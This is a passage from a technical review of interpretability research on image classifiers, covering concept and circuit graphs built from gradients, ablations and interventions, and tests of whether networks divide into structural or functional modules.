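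1. In the highest chosen layer, divide each photograph into regions with similar activations. Divide each region again using the activations of the next layer down, and continue to the lowest layer.
2. Cut out each region, set everything outside it to zero, enlarge it to the size of the input and run it through the network. Average each channel over its positions to get one list of activations per region.
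3. In each layer, sort these lists into 25 clusters and discard the small ones. Each remaining cluster is a concept, represented by its average list.
4. For each earlier and later concept, estimate whether a small step towards the earlier one brings the later layer's activations closer to the later one.

Step 4 extends concept activation vectors from class scores to internal layers. Let $h$ be the earlier layer's activations for a region $x$, $f(h)$ the later layer's activations and $q$ the average list of the later concept. A linear classifier that separates the earlier concept's regions from random images supplies the direction $v$. The sensitivity is

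$$
S(x)=-\nabla_h\|f(h)-q\|\cdot v.
$$

$S(x)$ is positive if a small step along $v$ brings the later activations closer to $q$. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but its description requires one.) The edge's weight is the share of the later concept's regions for which $S(x)$ is positive. Kowal and colleagues repeat the calculation with 20 sets of random images and keep only edges whose weights differ significantly from 0.5.

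In a graph for the class "jay" in GoogLeNet, two bird concepts in a late layer draw on concepts for bird parts, tree branches and background in an earlier layer. One contains blue jays and the other contains other jays.

#### Tests of the nodes and edges

To test the nodes, Kowal and colleagues subtracted one randomly chosen concept from the activations in each of four layers. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. But random directions are an easy baseline for a convolutional network, because a concept's average activations are never negative after a ReLU, so subtracting them also lowers the layer's overall activity. Subtracting concepts taken from an unrelated class would be a better control.

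*Explaining Convolutional Image Classifiers through Activation Maximisation, Feature Correlation and Explanatory Graphs* tested the edges by averaging the weights along every path from a concept to the class. It then ran the concept's regions through the network and added up the class logits. Concepts with stronger paths had higher totals. This suggests that the weights carry information about the class, although a total also depends on how many regions a concept has. The test didn't check any single edge by changing the earlier concept and measuring the later one.

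#### Comparing architectures

When Kowal and colleagues included every layer, the number of concepts peaked at about 20, roughly a third of the way through the network. It fell to about two in the last layer, typically the object and its background. The links from that layer to the class varied more in strength in transformers than in convolutional networks. For "tow truck", over half of ResNet-50's late concepts showed background, compared with one in a transformer.

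The method itself may produce part of this pattern. It sets the number of regions with the silhouette method, which compares clusters with one another and so can't return fewer than two. Lower layers subdivide the regions from higher layers, so they have more regions to form concepts from. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the number another way could produce different graphs, though they consider their results reliable in practice.

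They also used the graphs to investigate mistakes. ResNet-50 classified a tricycle as a rickshaw, and from the second layer onwards the region with the tricycle's folding hood was closer to the rickshaw concepts. They suggest the hood may have caused the mistake. Covering the hood and classifying the photograph again would test this.

### Where gradients mislead

Like TCAV scores, the weights in the connectome record only the sign of an effect, not its size. A weight of 0.1 means that a step towards the earlier concept moves the activations away from the later one in nine out of ten regions. The graph shows this consistent opposition as a faint line, which is easy to misread as a weak contribution. The average weight in the first of ResNet-50's four layers was 0.41, so edges below 0.5 are probably common.

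Gradients also describe only small changes. Suppose an upper unit computes

$$
1-\max(0,\,1-a),
$$

where $a$ is the activation of a lower unit. At $a=3$ the gradient is 0, which suggests that the lower unit doesn't matter, but setting $a$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. The opposite error occurs with $\max(0,\,a-5)$. At $a=6$ the gradient is 1, so the product of gradient and activation is 6, although the output is 1 and removing the lower unit can change it only by 1.

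The decision tree uses this product as each filter's contribution. Removing a whole part, as Zhang and colleagues did for birds, can expose such errors, but their comparison of individual filters can't because it treats the same product as the correct value.

Like other concept activation vectors, those in the connectome can also mix concepts that occur together. Cutting out the regions helps only if it separates these concepts, such as wheels from the asphalt beneath them. Chormai and colleagues warn that a network may hardly respond to directions derived from the statistics of its activations, and the connectome's clusters are derived this way too.

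### Edges from interventions

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, replace the gradient with ablation. They start with one photograph and select the units whose activation on it is among the top 1% across the dataset. They set each of these units to zero and measure how far every unit in the next layer falls. If $a_i$ is the normal activation of unit $i$ and $a_i^{(-c)}$ its activation without unit $c$, the strength of the edge is

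$$
s_{c\to i}=\frac{\max(0,\,a_i-a_i^{(-c)})}{\sum_k\max(0,\,a_k-a_k^{(-c)})}.
$$

An edge stays in the graph if this value is unusually high and the two units share more top-activating images than average. The search then continues from the newly connected units. For a photograph of a scoreboard, it found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including one each for the sky, flags and a clock.

Across 100 photographs, removing the units in these circuits lowered ResNet-50's average logit from 17.2 to 6.4. Removing the same number of random units lowered it to 15.7, and removing units outside the circuits lowered it to 16.1. The circuits therefore contain units that matter for these photographs. But they all start from units that are highly active on the photograph, and removing such units usually does more damage than removing inactive ones. A comparison with equally active units outside the circuits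 would show what the edges add.

Ablation didn't beat gradients in every test. When Kwon and colleagues removed edges in the last block of ResNet-50 in order of strength, an older gradient-based method was slightly better at identifying the most important ones.

In a study with 33 participants, more than 90% found the connections appropriate. This is partly because the method discards edges between units with few top images in common. It also sets negative effects to zero, so it can't find inhibition.

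Setting a unit to zero removes its influence on every later unit at once. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) instead intervene on single connections in vision transformers. Given a photograph of a zebra, they use an image generator to replace the zebra with plausible background. They then run the network on both images, substitute the edited image's signal on one connection, and discard the connection if the class score hardly changes. Because these substitute values come from a realistic image, they are less likely than zeros to disrupt the network artificially. After testing all connections, they check whether the network still recognises zebras when only the remaining connections carry the original signal. The resulting circuits were up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods.

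The same procedure in a convolutional network could replace a wheel detector's contribution to a car detector while leaving its contribution to a bicycle detector unchanged. In the transformer circuits, however, the nodes are attention heads and other large blocks without a known meaning, so the circuits show which routes carry the evidence for a class but not which visual features make up that evidence. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) addresses this by building circuits from replacement features, because circuits of polysemantic units are hard to interpret.

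### What an edge supports

The conclusion a reader can draw depends on how the method defines an edge:

| Source of the edge | What a strong edge supports |
|---|---|
| Stable relative position (explanatory graph) | The two patterns tend to occur together in the same arrangement. |
| Weight between units | The lower unit, when active, raises or lowers the upper unit's value before the ReLU. |
| Share of positive gradients (connectome) | A small step towards the earlier concept usually brings activations closer to the later one. |
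| Setting one unit to zero | On this photograph, the upper unit's activation depends on the lower unit. |
| Replacing one connection | On these photographs, the class score depends on the connection, given the others still in place. |

Only the weights do not depend on which photographs someone chooses. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) lists other choices that can change the graph for the same network, including the ablation rule and the performance measure. Different graphs may also reproduce the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) therefore defines a circuit only relative to an intervention and an evaluation method.

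Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, deal with the choice of photographs. They run a discovery method on many random subsets of the collection. A unit belongs to the circuit if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs select it, and stays out if more than a share $\tau$ reject it. Otherwise the method makes no decision. If each subset leaves out any given photograph with probability $p$, then with high confidence these decisions stay the same after any $r$ additions, deletions or replacements in the collection, where

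$$
r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.
$$

With $p=0.9$ and $\tau=0.95$, for example, $r$ is 5. In a circuit for "African crocodile", the method kept a unit for teeth and left out one for birds. On photographs unlike those used to find the circuits, the stable versions were up to 56% more accurate than the originals and used up to 41% fewer units. Anani and colleagues selected units, not connections, in these image experiments, so the results don't show whether edges can be equally stable. A stable circuit can also contain features that accompany the concept throughout the collection but aren't part of it, such as water around crocodiles.

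## Whether a network is divided into modules

A circuit for crocodiles contains units that the crocodile class depends on, but many other classes may depend on the same units. A module must do an identifiable job and depend little on the units outside it, which is a stricter standard. Researchers have not agreed on how to make this standard precise. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, found that different fields use the word for different properties, including limited interaction between parts, specialisation, and the freedom to reuse, recombine or replace parts.

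Most research on trained classifiers concerns two of these properties. A network has structural modularity if its units form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. It has functional modularity if different groups do separable jobs. The weights alone are enough to check for structural modularity, but checking for functional modularity means changing the network. Neurologists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) call this the gold standard and apply it to artificial networks in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*.

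### Two networks with the same hidden units

Suppose the last hidden layer of a network has two units for dogs, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and two for cars, $B_1$ and $B_2$. A second network has exactly the same hidden units and differs only in the weights that lead to its two class scores:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{First network:}\quad & \text{dog}=A_1+A_2, && \text{car}=B_1+B_2\\
\text{Second network:}\quad & \text{dog}=A_1+A_2-B_1-B_2, && \text{car}=B_1+B_2-A_1-A_2
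\end{aligned}
$$

Activation maximisation produces the same images for the hidden units of both networks, Network Dissection gives the units the same labels, and an explanatory graph arranges their peaks in the same way. The two networks also classify every photograph the same way, because the dog score minus the car score in the second network is exactly twice that difference in the first.

For a photograph with $A_1=3$, $A_2=2$ and $B_1=B_2=1$, the first network gives "dog" a score of 5 and "car" a score of 2, and the second gives them 3 and −3. Setting both B units to zero leaves the dog score at 5 in the first network but raises it from 3 to 5 in the second. Only the first network shows a double dissociation, because in the second each pair of units affects both scores.

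This difference appears only in the raw scores. The two networks would still predict the same class after any change to the hidden units, so measuring accuracy cannot distinguish them. Probabilities are also misleading because of softmax. Removing the B units raises the probability of "dog" from 95% to 99% even in the first network.

### Grouping units by their weights or their activity

The two networks do differ in their weights. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) look for structural modules by turning a network into a graph. In a convolutional network, each channel is a node, and the connection strength between two channels in neighbouring layers is the sum of the absolute values of the weights linking them. Inhibition therefore counts as much as excitation, which makes sense because either one makes a channel depend on another.

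They then divide the units into $k$ groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$ and score the division by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$
\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\operatorname{vol}(X_i)}.
$$

$W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the connections leading out of group $X_i$, and $\operatorname{vol}(X_i)$ is the total connection strength of each unit, summed over the group. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leads out of it.

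In the example, one group could contain the A units and the dog score, and the other the B units and the car score. No connection in the first network links these groups, so the n-cut is 0. In the second network, each group has a volume of 8, and its connections to the other group have a total strength of 4. The n-cut is therefore 4/8 + 4/8 = 1, which means half of each group's connection strength goes to the other group.

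A real network has far too many possible divisions to try them all. Spectral clustering finds a good one approximately:

1. Put the connection strengths into a matrix $A$, and each unit's total strength on the diagonal of a matrix $D$.
2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $D^{-1}(D-A)$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector contains one number per unit, so together they give every unit $k$ coordinates, and strongly connected units tend to get similar ones.
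3. Sort the units into $k$ groups by these coordinates, using the standard k-means algorithm.

For the first example network, a vector with 1 for each member of the dog group and 0 for each member of the car group is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, so the coordinates separate the groups perfectly.

When Filan and colleagues analyse convolutional networks, they leave out the fully connected layers at the end. The example networks differ only in their final weights, so this analysis would miss a difference like theirs.

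*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) uses the same clustering but also tries a graph based on activity. The strength between two channels in this graph is the square of their rank correlation over a set of images, so a group can contain channels with no connection between them. Squaring makes a strong negative correlation count as much as a strong positive one. If every photograph shows either a dog or a car, the A units are active exactly when the B units are not. The correlation between an A unit and a B unit is −1, its square is 1, and all four units belong in the same group in both example networks.

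### Comparison with shuffled networks

Even a network with random weights can be divided better in some ways than in others, so a low n-cut is weak evidence of modules by itself. Researchers therefore shuffle the weights within each layer, which changes their arrangement but not their values, then cluster the shuffled network in the same way and compare the results with those for the original.

An earlier paper from the same project, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), did this for fully connected networks with four groups. A second phase of training pruned each network, removing 90% of its weights. The training images were handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or small greyscale photographs (CIFAR-10). In every condition, the paper compared each of ten networks with 320 shuffles.

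| Training images | Dropout | Strength leaving its group, trained | Strength leaving its group, shuffled | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 50% | 51% | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 46% | 51% | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 47% | 50% | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 43% | 50% | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 52% | 50% | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 46% | 50% | 9 of 10 |

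The differences from the shuffled networks are consistent but small. Even in the most modular condition, 43% of the connection strength is between groups, and the paper describes the networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

The structure seems to come from learning. Networks trained on 60,000 random images with random labels could not learn the labels, and were no more clusterable than their shuffles. With only 3,000 random images, the ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all had a lower n-cut than every shuffle.

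The results for convolutional networks are mixed. Filan and colleagues used twelve groups and found that pruning did not make small convolutional networks more clusterable than their shuffles. Versions of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 were typically no more clusterable than their shuffles unless they were trained with both pruning and dropout. However, all six of the larger networks trained on ImageNet, including VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, were more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffles. Inception-V3 was also quite clusterable in absolute terms, probably because its designers built it from parallel branches.

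Filan and colleagues tested whether separate tasks lead to separate groups by training small convolutional networks on pairs of digits, with one digit in each colour channel. In one version, the digits were unrelated and the label was the last digit of their sum, so the network needed both. In the other, both digits always belonged to the same class. The first version produced somewhat more clusterable networks. This fits the idea that independent tasks encourage structural modules, although a low n-cut does not show that one group processes the first digit and another the second.

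### Removing and visualising whole groups

Researchers can test whether such groups matter by ablating all their units at once. The 2020 paper did this for a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, with its units divided into ten groups. It split each group into pieces by layer. A piece counted as important if it contained at least 5% of the layer's units and if removing it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than removing any of 100 random sets of the same size. Some pieces passed, but many were too small or had too little effect.

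Removing two pieces together can suggest how they depend on each other. For example, if removing an early piece lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, removing a later one lowers it by 8, and removing both lowers it by 10, then the later piece no longer matters once the early one is gone. This suggests that everything useful in the later piece came from the early one. But the same pattern would appear if removing the early piece had already reduced accuracy to chance, since removing the later one could not then lower it further.

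Hod and colleagues extended these tests to larger networks and compared each piece with 19 random sets of units of the same size from the same layer. They measured how much accuracy fell and how unevenly the drop was spread across the classes. They also used activation maximisation to synthesise a single image intended to excite all the units in a piece together. If one image can excite them all strongly, the units probably respond to related features.

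For each measure, let $x$ be the value for a piece and $\mu$ the average for the random sets. The table shows the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$, which is 1 if a piece is no different from a random set. A value of 1.2 corresponds to $x = 1.5\mu$.

| Network | Grouping | Loss of accuracy | Unevenness over classes | Response to one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | weights | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
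| VGG-16, ImageNet | activity | 1.13 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | weights | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | activity | 0.93 | 0.68 | 1.33 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | weights | 0.93 | 0.96 | – |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | activity | 0.98 | 0.98 | – |

In VGG-16, removing a typical group did more damage than removing random units, but in the other two networks it did less. In all three, the damage was spread more evenly over the classes than with random units, so the groups do not seem to be modules for particular classes, though the units in a group may still share lower-level features. When the grouping uses activity, the strong response to one image in the CIFAR-10 network is partly expected, because the method groups units that respond to the same images. The smaller effect for weight-based groups in VGG-16 is more informative, since that grouping used no images.

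These averages conceal some exceptional pieces. Hod and colleagues also ranked each piece among its random sets. If $p_i$ is the rank of piece $i$ as a fraction, with low values for the most damaging pieces, they calculated

$$
-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i,
$$

which is about 0.98 if the pieces are no different from random sets. Suppose two pieces do more damage than any random set ($p=0.025$) and two do less than nearly all of them ($p=0.925$). The statistic is then 1.9, although the average rank is close to the middle. For loss of accuracy, ResNet-18 had values between 1.29 and 1.42. Unusually many of its pieces were therefore important, even though the typical piece was not.

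Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to find groups that deserve closer study. The method does not identify what a group does or how it relates to other groups. The lesion tests measure accuracy, so they also could not distinguish the two example networks.

### What drives a unit and what it affects

Grouping by activity puts units together if the same images excite them, but one could also group units that have similar effects on the output. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call the first kind of similarity upstream and the second downstream. They used two measures of each:

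- how strongly the activations of two units vary together over a set of images (upstream)
- how similarly the two units react to small changes in the pixels (upstream)
- how similarly small changes in the two units affect the class scores (downstream)
- how much the effect of one unit on the network's error depends on the other (downstream)

The third measure distinguishes the two example networks, although the upstream measures are the same in both. In the first network, raising $A_1$ by 1 changes the dog and car scores by (1, 0), and raising $B_1$ by 1 changes them by (0, 1). The dot product of these changes is 1·0 + 0·1 = 0, so the two units have no downstream similarity. In the second network, the changes are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and their dot product is −2. The measure ignores the sign, so $A_1$ is as similar to $B_1$ as it is to $A_2$, and all four units form one group.

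Lange and colleagues applied the four measures, each with and without normalisation, to 249 small fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits. The upstream measures mostly grouped units in similar ways, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream groupings had little in common with the downstream ones. This mismatch was present in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. It is unclear how far the result applies to convolutional classifiers, but it is a reason not to assume that units with similar labels have similar effects.

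Dropout raised Lange and colleagues' modularity scores more than any other change to the training did, although they had expected it to spread each function over many units and so reduce modularity. The number of groups hardly changed, but the units within each group became near-copies of one another. Lange and colleagues think this may also explain why dropout lowers the n-cut. If so, part of the modularity in the earlier table is redundancy, which has little to do with dividing a task into separate jobs.

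### Separate wiring without separate jobs

Structural modules might still be a reliable sign of functional ones if the connections between them are sparse enough. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) tested this with a network divided in advance into two recurrent parts, each of which fed its activity back into itself over several time steps. Each part had 100 neurons and received its own handwritten digit. The network had to return one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. Each part could therefore specialise in its own digit and signal to the other only whether that digit was odd.

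If a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between the parts exists, a standard measure of structural modularity is

$$
Q=\frac12\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p},
$$

which rises from 0 with all the connections to 0.5 with none. Béna and Goodman used three measures of specialisation. One tested how well a small readout could identify each digit from each part, and another how closely each part's activity followed each digit. Both rose only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49, which means fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. The third, based on which weights the network needed for each digit, rose more gradually but stayed low until $Q$ reached about 0.4. At $Q=0.35$, a network could have little or no specialisation.

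One reason is that if a single connection from the first part reaches a neuron that feeds the whole second part, every neuron there can depend on the first part two steps later. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) similarly argues that structural modules become functional ones only if the paths through the network also stay within their boundaries.

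In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that the parts of a network specialised more when they had few neurons or few connections to each other, and when each part received only its own digit. Specialisation disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated, because knowing one then reveals much about the other. An ordinary image classifier meets few of the conditions that favoured specialisation, since all its channels receive the same image and the objects in photographs are correlated with their backgrounds. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments used small recurrent networks.

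Separable tasks may not be enough to produce modules either. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025), recurrent networks were trained to remember two independent signals. Their neurons responded to mixtures of both unless the training explicitly minimised the information shared between the network's two halves. With that constraint, the halves specialised first and became structurally separate later.

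*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) also encourages specialisation, by making groups of neurons compete for each input so that only some groups process it. The groups' activity came to correlate with particular classes, with almost no loss of accuracy. This does not show that the groups work independently, because the A and B units in both example networks also correlate with classes.

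### Finding the weights that a job needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue that grouping units cannot reveal functional modules, because two jobs can pass through the same unit and still use different weights. They therefore start with a job and search for the weights it needs. The trained weights $w_i$ stay fixed, and a mask $b_i$ keeps or removes each one:

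$$
w_i'=b_i\,w_i,\qquad b_i\in\{0,1\}.
$$

A second round of training adjusts the probability of keeping each weight. It rewards good performance on the chosen job and penalises keeping weights that the job doesn't need. Inverting the finished mask removes exactly the weights it had kept, which tests whether the network can still do another job without them.

Csordás and colleagues looked at whether a network uses different weights for different jobs and the same weights when it repeats a job, as a modular solution should. They tested the first property with a network that either added or multiplied two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both. The two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between, which suggests some specialisation.

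For the second property, a network had to add two separate pairs of numbers and give the last two digits of each sum. One adder would have been enough, since a feedforward network received only one pair at a time during training. Applying the mask for the first pair kept accuracy on that pair at 100% but reduced accuracy on the second to 1%, which is chance. With the mask inverted, accuracy on the second pair was 94%. The network had learned addition twice, in two nearly separate sets of weights. Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks have difficulty learning to send different inputs to the same place in the same format.

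A convolutional layer applies each filter at every position, so it does not have to learn the same feature separately for each position. It has no such mechanism for other changes, such as mirroring. Inception V1 has separate units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and it may have learned nearly the same feature twice.

Csordás and colleagues took convolutional classifiers trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and, for each class, trained a mask over the weights using only the other nine. Accuracy dropped sharply on the omitted class but only slightly on the others. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network classified aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against blue backgrounds. This suggests that some weights serve a single class, even though classifiers are thought to share most of their features between classes. However, the mask may also remove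 weights that the network normally uses for the other nine classes but does not need.

Functional separation can also occur on a larger scale. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Dobs and colleagues in which convolutional networks learned to recognise both faces and objects. The networks divided into two subnetworks, one for each task, although nothing in their design required this.

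Like linear probes, masks may select a solution that the original network never used. Béna and Goodman point out that a suitable mask can find a subnetwork that performs well even in a network with random weights. In their experiments, masks worked substantially better on trained networks than on random ones, which is the comparison needed to rule out that the mask alone produced the performance.

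### Modules that consist of directions

All these methods look for modules made of units or individual weights. A network could also use different directions in the same layer for two separate jobs. In the first section's example, one concept raises two units, and another raises the first unit and lowers the second. If each concept serves a separate job, setting either unit to zero disturbs both jobs. But removing the direction (1, 1) affects only the first job and removing (1, −1) affects only the second, which is a double dissociation that zeroing either unit would not reveal.

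Saha and colleagues search for such directions in three stages. They first assign units to two jobs without combining units, then allow any rotation of the layer, and finally allow linear maps that can also stretch and skew it. At each stage, part of the layer can belong to neither group, since a layer represents more than two things.

They tested this on recurrent networks that had learned eleven cognitive tasks, using one task that required responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and another that required choosing the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with tanh activations, removing groups of units produced no double dissociation (a score of 0.00), while removing directions scored 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a general linear map. In networks with softplus activations, even removing groups of units scored 0.59. The activation function can therefore influence whether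 modules line up with units, and ReLU, like softplus, has no upper limit.

For vision models, Saha and colleagues separated an image's content from its artistic style. They trained the map on sets of pictures that showed the same scene in different styles or different scenes in the same style. They then found each test image's nearest neighbours in each of the two parts of the layer. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, neighbours in the style part were 16 times as likely to share the image's style as those in the content part. With whole units, the ratio was only 1.1. General linear maps also worked best for VGG and ConvNeXt networks, but they separated style poorly in ResNets.

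The evidence from vision models is weaker than that from the recurrent networks. Finding neighbours shows that content and style can be read separately, but not that the classifier uses them separately. Saha and colleagues propose the missing test, which is to remove the content directions and check whether object recognition suffers while texture judgments do not.

### Recombining values in an image generator

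Image generators allow a different definition of a module. Besserve and colleagues consider all the combinations of channel values that a generator can produce in one layer. Let $\mathcal V$ be this set, $\mathcal V_E$ the values that a group $E$ of channels can take, and $\mathcal V_{\bar E}$ the values that the other channels can take. The group is a module if

$$
\mathcal V=\mathcal V_E\times\mathcal V_{\bar E},
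$$

which means that any values of the group can occur together with any values of the rest. If the group can represent long or short hair and the other channels can represent two faces, the generator must be able to produce all four combinations. They need not be equally common. Hair colour and skin colour are correlated in photographs, for example, but a generator could still represent them in separate modules.

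To find candidate modules, Besserve and colleagues take one channel at a time, replace its values with those from another image, and record how much each pixel changes on average. They then group channels that affect similar regions. In a generator trained on celebrity portraits, they found three groups, one each for the background, the face and the hair. When they repeated the grouping on different subsets of the channels, more than 90% of the channels shared by two subsets were put in the same group both times. Agreement dropped considerably when they used four groups instead of three.

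Swapping a whole group between two samples transferred the matching feature, so one person's facial features could appear with another's hair without visible seams. In BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, swaps between a koala and a teddy bear produced a teddy bear in a tree. In both BigGAN and a higher-resolution portrait generator, swaps worked better when they covered two successive layers.

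The method groups channels by where they change the image, so it favours features that occupy separate regions. A group that controlled the lighting of the whole scene would be harder to find. The definition also requires every combination to be possible, and a few convincing hybrids don't prove that.

In a classifier, the same definition would not show whether two groups have separate effects. The two example networks have identical hidden layers, so the same combinations of A and B values can occur in both, but swapping the B values changes the dog score only in the second. In a generator, such interference would be visible in the output, for example if swapping the hair also altered the face.

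Two class scores are enough to detect the interference in this small example, but class scores miss much more in a real classifier. An ImageNet classifier reduces its internal values to 1,000 scores, whereas BigGAN turns its own into a colour image of 256×256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers. If a swap lowers the dog score from 8 to 7, it may have slightly weakened one dog feature, or it may have destroyed several features while strengthening others by almost as much. A normal score also doesn't show that the hybrid activations are plausible, since CaffeNet recognised a bell pepper in an image that looked like noise to people.

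A decoder could turn the hybrid activations into a picture, but it might add plausible details that the activations do not contain. A more direct test would be to paste the object from one photograph onto the background of another and run the composite through the classifier. If the swapped channels form a module for the object, the later layers should respond to the hybrid activations much as they do to the composite photograph. This test would work only for features that someone can recombine in a photograph, such as an object and its background.
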